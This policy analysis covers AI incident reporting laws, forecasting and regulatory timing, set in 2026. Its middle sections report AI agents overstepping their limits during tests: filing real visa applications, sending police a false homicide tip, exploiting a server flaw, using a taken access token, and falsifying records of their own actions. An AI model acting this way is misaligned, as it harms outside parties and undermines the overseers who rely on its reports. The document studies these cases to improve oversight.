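A model can be almost impossible to refute even when all its assumptions are explicit. There is no agreed way to measure µ or enmity, so the race model is compatible with very different behaviour. For example, Anthropic's decision to delay training is not clear evidence against a race to cut corners, because the model also predicts that a team with a large enough lead will take full precautions when capabilities are public.

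The AI Futures Project takes more of a risk with its forecasts. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. If it hasn't arrived by the end of that year, readers will have a good reason to trust the forecasters less. But the forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so if governments or companies do slow AI development, it will be difficult to tell whether the forecast was wrong or the slowdown worked.

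### Using models and records together

That forecast also shows how measurements feed into models. The AI Futures Project originally based its predictions on METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI could complete. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said this method had "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knew what length of task would correspond to a fully automated programmer. The update added two other measures, revenue and how much AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies, but the forecasts barely changed.

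In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds that AI able to replace the best researchers would arrive before 2029. METR then estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. By November, all the forecasters thought such AI would probably arrive in 2027. Updating on a surprising measurement is sensible, but METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Guidance based on the new forecast therefore depends heavily on one rough estimate, and a better measurement would be very useful.

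Models can also reduce the testing needed for rare failures. Suppose an agent can cause a disaster only if two safeguards fail in the same run. A company shows with 3,000 clean tests that the first fails at most once in 1,000 runs, and with 30,000 clean tests that the second fails at most once in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both safeguards will fail together at most about once in ten million runs. The company needed 33,000 tests to reach that figure, whereas testing for the joint failure directly would have taken 30 million.

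Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards gives the combined risk only if the failures are independent, and incidents are a good way to find out that they aren't. In Tempe, automation complacency meant that the operator became a weaker safeguard as the software became more reliable. Testing the software and an alert operator separately would have missed this, and multiplying their failure rates would have underestimated the risk, perhaps by a great deal.

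Models can also show which data are missing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that limiting companies to using 15% of their computing power to make AI more capable, starting in January 2027, would delay an AI-driven surge in progress by about a year. To apply this cap, regulators would need to know how companies divide their computing power, so the paper proposes regular disclosures checked by an independent auditor. The disclosures would be useful even to someone who rejected the cap, because they would show how much computing power companies use for safety research.

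An easier addition to incident investigations could help test the race model. When a company has weakened a safeguard or ignored a warning, investigators could ask what its managers believed about their rivals' progress at the time. If managers did this more often when they thought a competitor was close, that would support the advice to reduce rivalry. If they did it just as often when they thought they were far ahead, merging teams or building trust between them would probably do less good than the model predicts.

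## How do incident findings enter laws and official guidance?

Investigators can ask managers what they believed about their rivals only if somebody has reported the incident. The US federal government has required American self-driving car companies to report crashes since 2021. Developers of the most advanced AI have newer and narrower reporting duties. Most of what the public learned about their failures in 2026 came from companies that chose to disclose them or from the organisations their models had broken into.

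### From crash reports to a recall

On 29 June 2021, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, ordered companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars or driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises. The order applied if the system had been on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. Companies had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an airbag or left a vehicle needing a tow. They had to report minor crashes of self-driving cars monthly.

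A single crash can lead to binding decisions, as one involving Cruise did. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The department said in its order that Cruise had met with officials and shown them video only up to the first stop, and that they had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise disputed this account of the meeting. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that the cars would stay still after such a crash, and in September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports.

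The recall came within six weeks, whereas the NTSB took 20 months to finish its report on the Tempe crash. But the recall and the suspension applied only to Cruise. They also depended more on video of the crash than on the report form, which had omitted the most important fact. The reporting order probably helped mainly by making that omission punishable.

NHTSA relaxed the order with effect from 16 June 2025, giving companies five days to report a serious crash. They no longer had to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a vehicle needed a tow, and they had to report minor self-driving crashes only if the property damage exceeded about $1,000. This saves companies and officials work on trivial crashes, but it also makes trends harder to interpret. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that self-driving incidents fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles between 2024 and 2025, a period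 that spans the change. The new threshold could easily explain part of the fall, but to explain all of it, the threshold would have had to remove more than 700 reports in about six months, which seems a lot when the year's total was 1,021.

### Anthropic's disclosures

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published a report on unintended actions its models had taken during tests. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one case in which a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that this produced 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and nineteen in August. The department had processed none of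 them. The first application did no apparent damage, but a review that caught it in May could have prevented the other nineteen.

In the second, more disturbing case, Anthropic had asked a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page had a tip form for an unsolved killing in Philadelphia. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description, and submitted the form anonymously. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The tip was flagged as spam, and nobody investigated it.

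Other models did things that look more like hacking. Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a scientific tool hosted by a university, so it found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run its own commands there. Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried a database without paying the fee. Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour to persistence, meaning the model works around an obstacle when it should stop.

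Anthropic has cut its internal tests off from the live internet until it is satisfied with its monitoring. It also built tools that blocked every case in the report when the company tested them, though the designers already knew what the tools had to catch, as with Uber's and OpenAI's revised systems.

Philadelphia's police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. The two parts of that delay were very unequal:

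| Step | Date | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The model submits the tip | 18 July | – |
| Anthropic discovers it | 28 September | 72 |
| Anthropic tells the police | 7 or 8 October | 9 or 10 |

Legal deadlines for reporting usually start when a company discovers an incident. In this case, a 72-hour limit would have informed the police about a week sooner, and a 15-day limit would have made no difference. Nearly nine-tenths of the delay came before Anthropic discovered the incident, so better monitoring would have helped the police much more than a stricter deadline.

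Other companies' delays are a better argument for reporting deadlines. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how OpenAI discovered that an agent had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, waited a month to tell the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

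### Did these incidents produce the October practices?

The timing suggests that Anthropic's disclosure may have prompted federal guidance, but doesn't establish that it did. President Trump had created an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that, after the disclosure, the task force told AI companies to disclose unauthorised agent behaviour immediately and called this "not optional". At its first formal meeting, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for companies to report incidents. The next day, 16 October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents when companies train and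 test AI agents.

But NIST had been working on the subject for months. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a meeting of more than 400 people on 14 May, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Raunak and Cihon's slides from that meeting, *AI Incident Management* (2026), quote the government's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which called for including AI in existing incident response plans. A week is also very little time for three agencies to write and clear a technical document from scratch.

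CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) presents the practices in the context of a summer in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta escaped from tests. It then quotes the agencies as writing that "these incidents" show the importance of traditional security, but in the agencies' document the phrase refers to incidents that "might occur" during training and evaluation. The NSA's press release (2026) gives the growing use of AI as the reason for the practices and names no particular event. The summer's escapes very likely added urgency and may have influenced the details, but the evidence doesn't show that any one of them led the agencies to write the document.

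### What the practices ask for

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as a significant "uninstructed" action by an agent that breaks the rules or weakens the safeguards its operator set to limit the task or keep humans in charge. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's preferred term for AI. The rules can be explicit or implicit, and an action can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

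"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to do it. The malicious email that could make Microsoft's Copilot reveal private information would be a cybersecurity incident and not primarily a control incident, because the agent would have been following an attacker's commands. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like control incidents, which seems right, since the model was supposed to stay in a practice environment. The police tip is harder to classify. Anthropic hadn't forbidden the model to submit forms, so somebody would have to argue that a ban on giving police false information was implicit. They would also have to argue that one anonymous tip was "significant".

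The NSA's press release is slightly unclear because it describes control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts". The document itself also includes cases where an agent defeated a company's controls but stayed within its systems. A company that relied on the release could leave these cases out. They are worth recording because they show which safeguards failed before anyone outside the company was hurt.

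The ten practices fall into five stages. For each stage, there was a failure in 2026 that the practices might have prevented or limited:

| Stage | Practices | A failure that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; trained and ready staff | Anthropic's instructions left form submissions open |
| Detect | Monitoring for unexpected activity; checks on the monitors | Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip |
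| Respond | Evidence; stopping the activity | OpenAI let a hacking test continue after the alert of 27 June |
| Recover | Stronger containment before work resumes | OpenAI resumed tests two days after finding a serious compromise |
| Report | Affected parties; government; the public | OpenAI emailed a public inbox about the Medicare breach |

Much of the advice on preparation is concrete. Agents should have access only to what the task needs, run on single-use infrastructure, and communicate with each other only through intended channels. Where possible, they should reach only an approved list of sites. Companies should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often. An approved list would have kept the visa agent off the State Department's website, but it would also have ruled out the Philadelphia test, which ran on random webpages. A company may think such realism is worth some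 risk.

Under the practices, companies should preserve evidence after an incident, keep logs that nobody can alter undetected, reconstruct what the agents did and analyse the root causes. They should then write an internal after-action report on what went wrong and how people responded, and strengthen their controls before resuming. Hoefer argues that such records would also help insurers, standards bodies and courts. Ezell and colleagues lacked such records for the Copilot flaw.

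CyberScoop also reports that the agencies want executives to hear about the risks and then be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. With this practice, OpenAI's leaders might have learned of the agents' message board sooner, but it would have made less difference for executives who, according to the *New York Times*, had already been warned.

The document is voluntary, which limits its effect. Companies set their own criteria for how severe an incident is, and the agencies list severity scores as future work, so two developers could follow the same practices and put identical events in different categories. The document also recommends independent auditors, but a company that invites an auditor can still decide what the auditor sees, as OpenAI did with METR.

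### What the law requires

Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires an AI company to report that its agent has broken out of a test. The task force called disclosure compulsory, but it isn't obvious what would happen to a company that refused. State and European rules are firmer:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | In force |
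| Trigger | "Critical safety incident" | Essentially the same | "Serious incident" |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Who receives the report | State Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour warnings, an appropriate authority such as the police | DIGIT, a new state agency | EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
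| Hugging Face incident | Below the threshold, according to officials | Law not yet in effect | OpenAI notified the authorities, though it may not have had to |

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, with the same 72-hour deadline and start date as New York's. The EU's voluntary code of practice for developers sets specific time limits for "undue delay", from two to 15 days depending on the harm.

Under California's definition, a break-in at another company might not count. The definition covers tampering with or theft of model weights, or loss of control over a model, if these lead to death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. Finally, the definition covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but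 only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their own actions, so a lawyer could argue that this last provision applied. California's officials evidently didn't think the incident qualified.

Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the American states' reporting threshold. New York's deadline is much shorter than California's normal one, but it applies only to incidents that must be reported. Legislators who want reports of cases like the Hugging Face one would first need to broaden the definition of a reportable incident.

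OpenAI's duty to report was less clear in the EU. The Act defines a serious incident as one that causes death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment, and arguably none of these happened. Non-binding guidance from the European Commission also includes cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI notified the authorities anyway. According to Fischer and Presta, the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. So even an uncertain duty gave a regulator a reason to ask for more information, which didn't happen in California.

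### Proposals to widen the duties

In September 2026, GovAI made seven recommendations for improving these laws:

1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to tell which agent did something.
5. Specify which data developers must keep.
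6. Try out safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

Recent incidents support some of these better than others. The second is very well supported because the Hugging Face break-in, the visa applications and the police tip all happened during tests. The fifth is too, because Anthropic found the false tip after 72 days, when a log kept for only 30 days would have been gone. On attribution, OpenAI took four days to link its models to a break-in that Hugging Face had already announced, and Philadelphia's police had no way of knowing that an AI had written the tip.

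The case for near-miss reports also looks good, although it relies more on hindsight. If OpenAI had reported the serious compromise it found on 5 July, a regulator able to read the report and respond within two days might have asked whether it was safe to restart on 7 July. The recommendation on safe harbours has the least support from AI incidents because nobody has tried one.

CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, argues for combining mandatory company reports of certain incidents, voluntary company reports of others, and reports from members of the public about what companies missed or concealed. Each source misses different incidents, because mandatory reporting covers only what the law defines, voluntary reporting depends on goodwill, and the public sees only what happens in public. Hugging Face's announcement of its own break-in illustrates why reports from outsiders matter.

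CSET also recommends one national framework with a standard classification, and warns that separate state schemes will produce data that nobody can combine. CSET wrote this before the current American laws were passed, when it found no significant legislation on the subject. The risk now seems somewhat smaller because the states have copied each other's definition, but reports will still go to different offices on different timetables.

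All the rules so far focus on the largest developers. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that this leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run, and the agents that businesses build with them. New York's law covers models based on the money and computing power used to train them. Matias and Zhang would instead base coverage on how much an agent can do on its own, where it works and which tools it has. They would also have companies throughout the supply chain report incidents, because the developer of an open model often can't see what happens after someone downloads it.

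Their evidence that this is urgent mostly concerns exposure and potential harm. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated that publicly available models could power a worm (a program that copies itself from one device to another) and adapt its strategy as it spread. Developers had also released hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and Meta's agent system, Muse, passed four million users soon after its release in September. None of this shows how often such agents cause harm, but the absence of reports from this part of the market isn't reassuring, because nobody has to make them. The Australian gym's booking trouble became known through a news story, and no rule for frontier developers would have required anyone to report it.

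Extending the duty to small businesses would be hard because a gym, for example, may not know which model its customer's assistant runs on, or may not recognise a strange booking as an AI incident. Matias and Zhang suggest infrastructure that makes reporting easier, and common standards for incident reports and the analyses that follow. Without such support, a broad legal duty would probably leave it unclear why a business had reported nothing, the same ambiguity that the Cornell students found in New York.

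### Candour, overload and secrecy

An honest incident report may become evidence against the company that wrote it. Hoefer points out that the details most useful for preventing another incident, such as what engineers knew and when, are also useful to prosecutors and people suing the company. Matias and Zhang think the RAISE Act already gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting. Criminal hacking law is probably a smaller worry for now. The main American statute requires intentional unauthorised access, and Fischer and Presta doubt that anyone clearly meets that test when an agent acts by itself.

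Aviation handles this problem differently for close calls and accidents. In 1976, the American aviation regulator handed its scheme for reporting close calls to NASA, partly because crews were likely to be franker with an agency that couldn't punish them. The regulator also waives penalties for people who report an unintentional violation within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes. The NTSB investigates accidents, and the law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. A safe harbour for AI could have similar limits, so that a company would get credit for reporting a failure but no immunity for causing serious harm. It is unclear how many reports the waiver itself produced, because crews were also reporting to an agency they had more reason to trust.

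Fear seems to be only part of the reason that incidents go unreported in medicine. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department found that hospital staff had entered only about 14% of harmful events into their hospitals' reporting systems, partly because they misunderstood what counted as harm. CSET likewise concludes that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare. A nurse who didn't recognise an event as an incident wouldn't report it, even with immunity. Vague terms in the federal definition, such as "significant" and "implicit", are therefore a practical problem for AI companies as well as a legal one.

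Anthropic disclosed its autumn cases without a safe harbour, so some candour is possible without one. But outsiders cannot know what it left out, and a company with more to lose might have disclosed less. The Cruise case shows that penalties can also be useful. An incomplete report should leave a company worse off than an honest one, or the company will have little reason to include the worst details.

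The worry that officials would be overloaded with reports is reasonable too. CyberScoop reports that many of the companies' researchers think there could have been hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes over the summer of 2026. If each one led to a long report within 72 hours, officials could easily miss the important ones. Narrow reporting duties avoid that, but the current American thresholds are so narrow that they may produce no reports.

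NASA's scheme receives about 100,000 reports a year, and its staff screen them and analyse only some in depth. NHTSA's original order also set priorities by requiring reports of serious crashes within a day and of minor ones in a monthly batch. An AI regulator could similarly ask for a short notice of any serious incident within three days, a full analysis later, and a monthly list of near misses. It could raise the reporting threshold after a year if the lists were mostly trivial. It should then publish the date of the change prominently, so that nobody takes the drop in reports to mean that incidents have become less frequent.

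Secrecy is harder to solve. A regulator that promises confidentiality may receive more reports, but other developers can't learn from reports they never see. The federal practices encourage companies to share information publicly, but companies can decline. According to GovAI, EU law doesn't require developers to share what they learned either. Anthropic withheld the names of government agencies its models had affected, citing security and the agencies' requests. That is understandable when a flaw might still be unfixed.

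NASA removes names and identifying details from incident reports before publishing them. This works well in aviation, where any of thousands of crews could have filed a report about a misread altitude. But only a handful of companies train the most advanced AI models, so readers could often guess who wrote an anonymous report about one. A regulator could wait and publish several companies' cases together, grouped by the control that failed. That would hide the companies better, but it would delay a warning that another developer might need the same week. Urgent technical details would have to go to other developers privately and much sooner.

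## Should rule-makers wait for more evidence?

California, New York and the European Union wrote their reporting duties with little evidence that such duties make AI safer, because studies of outcomes are rare. Legislators are doing much the same on other AI issues. American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). Members of the new Congress also want to regulate AI, but according to *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), their bills would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation.

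AI systems improve from month to month, but evidence about their effects takes much longer to collect. Lawmakers who act too early may entrench a rule that does nothing or makes matters worse, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report*. The report recommends no particular policy, which may be why Stephen Casper, Rishi Bommasani and Sayash Kapoor could all help to write it despite giving different answers to the dilemma.

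### The case for waiting

In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, legal scholars Dickinson and Frazier (2025) make the fullest recent argument for patience. They think lawmakers are much more likely to go wrong by rushing than by waiting too long. Their main reason is that statutes are "sticky", because companies reorganise around a new law and the people who earn a living from compliance gain an interest in keeping it. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) also observes that rules tend to persist even when new evidence supports changing them, but concludes that regulators should build learning into the rules.

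A mistaken rule can also spread. California's flammability standard for furniture in practice became the national standard, and it filled homes with flame retardants whose possible toxicity people understood only later. In AI, Dickinson and Frazier object to laws that cover models above a set threshold of computing power. Legislators meant the threshold to catch only the largest models, but ordinary models pass it as the technology advances.

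The pseudonymous engineer prof serious (2026), in *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, argues that rules based on speculative harms can "protect incumbents and obstruct the experimentation needed to understand risk". The Cato Institute's *Why AI Overregulation Could Kill World's Next Tech Revolution* gives self-driving cars and healthcare tools as examples of how delay also harms people, since they would have saved lives if they had arrived sooner.

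In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan question whether it is fair for a government to stop a company from releasing a model because criminals might misuse it, since this burdens the company and its honest customers. They compare this with the American government's attempts to restrict encryption software, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer. The government eventually gave up most of those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend money on resilience, for example by helping hospitals find flaws in their software and by screening orders for synthetic biological materials.

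Dickinson and Frazier would leave most problems to the courts. Someone defamed by a chatbot can already sue, and a trial brings out facts about the failure that no legislator could have predicted. If lawmakers insist on a statute, Dickinson and Frazier recommend a sunset clause, so that it expires unless evidence justifies renewal, and a sunrise clause, so that it starts only once an agency can enforce it. They also want lawmakers to specify in advance how the statute's effects will be reviewed.

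The argument for waiting is weakest where it relies on the courts. A loan applicant who can't tell that a model rejected most of the neighbours has no reason to sue, and a near miss produces no plaintiff. A stronger argument is that rules are hard to reverse, but some are harder to reverse than others. NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting order after four years, and an agency can usually amend its own order more easily than a legislature can repeal a statute.

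### The case for rules that produce evidence

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept that policy needs evidence, but argue that demanding too much of it before acting makes it harder to get, because the evidence that companies and researchers produce unprompted is skewed. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening its users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Research also focuses more on harms that are easy to measure, such as openly offensive answers, than on subtler bias in how a model describes different groups.

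Deciding whether to wait for more evidence is hardest when the harm would be unprecedented. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say engineers neglected warnings partly because of those successes. Nine successful flights are too few to rule out even a one-in-four chance of disaster on each flight.

Industries have also exploited the demand for evidence to resist regulation. A cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of climate change too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues compare these statements with recent ones about AI, which closely resemble them.

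The resemblance to the tobacco industry's defense is a good reason to check who is asking for more evidence on AI and what would satisfy them, but it doesn't show that their claims are wrong. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so by 1965 the industry's defenders were resisting evidence that already existed. The tobacco case is therefore more like deepfakes, which have hundreds of recorded victims, than like catastrophes that nobody has observed. Encryption is a historical example of the opposite mistake, regulating too early, and we can't tell from past errors which one AI policy is about to repeat.

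The most useful part of the paper is its distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, and process rules, which limit how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can justify postponing a ban. They think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, and they list 15 goals for such rules. Six of them show how the rules would produce evidence:

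| Goal | What the law would do | What others could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Model registration | Make developers register advanced models, even those for internal use | Which models exist before the public sees them |
| Independent risk assessment | Make an outside body report its access, methods and findings | Whether the developer's own assessment holds up |
| Monitoring after release | Make developers report regularly on uses and effects | How much people use a system, and for what |
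| Shutdown procedures | Make developers document any plans for switching a system off | Whether anybody has prepared for an emergency |
| Comparison in court | Let courts compare a defendant's documents with its competitors' | Whether the company took less care than others |
| Whistleblower protection | Ban retaliation and reward people who report violations | What managers left out of the official documents |

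The 15 goals also include timely incident reporting. The least familiar goal is to let courts compare developers' risk records. Lawyers often advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an engineer's worried email can later help somebody sue. If every developer had to document its risks, a company could no longer protect itself by writing little down, because its records would compare badly with its rivals'. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions that Casper and colleagues examined had such a rule. The European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 goals, and the United States had adopted one by setting up an AI safety institute.

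Casper and colleagues seem right that making a few extra companies register would only add some paperwork. Other process rules can be much more expensive. Dickinson and Frazier give the example of American environmental impact statements, which can cost $250,000 to $2 million each, although government auditors found little information on what the process costs or achieves. New York's hiring law was also a process rule, but researchers couldn't tell from the published audits how many employers were breaking it. Rule-makers therefore need a way to test whether a rule meant to produce evidence does so.

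### Using evidence and generating it

Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, and 16 co-authors were more cautious in 2024. As quoted by Casper and colleagues, they wanted risks to meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues found the group's research agenda too vague to act on and objected that five of the 17 authors had not disclosed their ties to companies that regulation might affect.

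A slightly larger group around Bommasani has since disclosed many such ties and made more specific proposals. It wants governments to encourage testing before release, monitor harm after release, and make large developers tell the public more about their safety practices. It also wants legal protection for outside researchers, who often have to try to break a model's safeguards to find out whether they work. Doing so can violate the developer's terms of service and get the researchers banned or sued.

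The group asks researchers to measure marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. If a model gives would-be attackers little that they couldn't find online, restricting it will achieve little. Checks by sellers of dangerous biological materials could help whether or not an attacker used AI, so a government can improve them without first settling the argument about AI.

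Casper's and Bommasani's groups differ fairly little. Both want more disclosure, outside testing and monitoring, and both cite tobacco as a warning. They differ more on using computing power as a threshold. Casper and colleagues accept it for process rules because mistakes there have minor consequences, while Bommasani's group warns against relying on it alone.

Even some critics of strong intervention agree on the need to learn more. Narayanan (one of Bommasani's co-authors) and Kapoor treat reducing uncertainty as a major goal of policy in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, Esmer and Ozel (2026) call for a standard, independently verified system for tracking harm. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, would start by requiring reports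 of a narrow set of severe events and leave reporting of milder ones voluntary.

### What the disagreement depends on

Whether rule-makers should wait depends largely on whether it is harder to undo the harm from acting too late or from acting too early. A developer can't recall a model once it has released the weights for anyone to download, so a government that waits may lose the chance to act. Advocates of waiting worry more that nobody will repeal a law passed too early.

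AI's rapid change is a reason to wait, because it makes detailed rules obsolete. For example, developers found ways to get better results from models by using more computing power while they run, and a threshold based on training doesn't count that power. But rapid change also makes evidence obsolete, which is a reason not to wait. The *International AI Safety Report* used evidence published before December 2025, and by the following July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

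An article in The Dispatch compares waiting to a real option, a finance term for the right to invest later without committing now. This is probably the best argument for patience, but such an option is valuable only if useful information arrives before it expires. Developers hold most of the information about AI risks. If they don't have to share it, a regulator could wait two years and know little more than at the start.

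People also disagree about whose losses count, since a rule can delay a product that would help its users, while waiting can leave a harmful product on sale. A company that would lose sales under a ban but would not have to compensate victims has reason to prefer waiting, even when the danger is considerable.

In an invented example, a regulator could ban AI agents from making payments for a year, which would cost their users $20 million in lost benefits. If the agents are dangerous, a year without a ban would cause $100 million of harm. The regulator could instead require reports at a cost of $2 million, find out after six months whether the agents are dangerous and, if so, ban them for the remaining six.

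| Choice | Cost if the agents are dangerous | Cost if they are safe |
|---|---|---|
| Ban them now | $20 million | $20 million |
| Wait a year | $100 million | $0 |
| Require reports, then decide | 2 + 50 + 10 = $62 million | $2 million |

If p is the probability that the agents are dangerous, the expected costs in millions are 20 for the ban, 100p for waiting and 2 + 60p for requiring reports. Waiting is cheapest when p is below 5%, and the ban is cheapest when p is above 30%. Between those values, the regulator should require reports.

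The answer changes quickly with the assumptions:

- **The harm is much worse.** If a year of dangerous agents would cause $2 billion of harm, perhaps because some of it was permanent, the ban would be cheapest at any probability above about 2%.
- **The ban is sticky.** If repealing an unnecessary ban took five years, it would cost $100 million, and the ban would be cheapest only above 70%. A one-year sunset clause would bring that back down to 30%.
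- **The reports are useless.** If they revealed nothing, requiring them would always cost $2 million more than waiting.

The probability has to come from outside the calculation, and it is usually the main disagreement about AI. But the calculation shows that two people who agree on the probability could still choose different policies, because one thinks the harm would be permanent and the other thinks the law would be.

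### Deciding in advance what would trigger action

People who can't agree on how likely a danger is may still agree on what to do if it appears. An if-then commitment states in advance which finding will trigger which action. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a developer that promises stronger security, tighter controls on deployment and real-time monitoring if its model could meaningfully help novices make and use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

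In 2025, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks, and such commitments are a key part of them. OpenAI's framework sets two capability levels. A model with "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity needs safeguards, and if a model has "Critical" capability, the company must halt further development until its protections meet a specified standard.

How a policy treats inconclusive tests can matter as much as the threshold. Suppose the threshold is success on 50% of a set of dangerous tasks, and a model scores 45% with a margin of error of 10 percentage points. A company that promised to act unless the model was clearly below the threshold would have to act, while one that promised to act only if the model was clearly above it could carry on. In 2025 several developers took the cautious approach and added safeguards because they couldn't rule out that a new model had crossed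 a threshold.

Companies still write the thresholds, run most of the tests and interpret the results. Bengio and colleagues report that outsiders have rarely assessed whether companies follow their frameworks, and that these frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical limits on risk found in aviation and nuclear power. Whether a model has crossed a threshold can also be debatable. METR, for example, had doubts about whether Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

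Legislators could write conditional rules too, and a sunrise clause is a simple one, but they would need to choose the trigger carefully. If a stricter rule took effect after the tenth reported incident, companies would have a good reason not to report the tenth. An incident is also a poor trigger when the harm can't be undone, because the rule would take effect only after the harm had happened. Independent tests of what a model can do would be better triggers in such cases, though they are imperfect.

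### What evidence do companies give regulators?

American agencies usually must invite and consider public comments on a proposed rule before issuing the final version. Some scholars worry about information capture, in which companies gain influence by submitting more technical material than officials or other groups can handle. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines the evidence that different groups cite in their comments.

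The researchers searched federal records for AI-related dockets, the files that agencies open for proposed rules and requests for information. They kept 40 dockets, from 10 agencies, that had led to some government response. These dockets had received 13,698 comments. The researchers removed 10,452 comments that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. They also removed near-identical campaign letters and files without readable text, which left 2,664 comments.

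A language model extracted the citations. When the researchers compared its work with comments they had annotated by hand, about 80% of the citations it extracted were correct, and it found between 81% and 90% of those present. They then used a regression to compare commenters at equal length, allowing for differences between dockets and for organisations that had commented more than once. The table shows how many sources each group cited for every one that a business cited:

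| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.2* |
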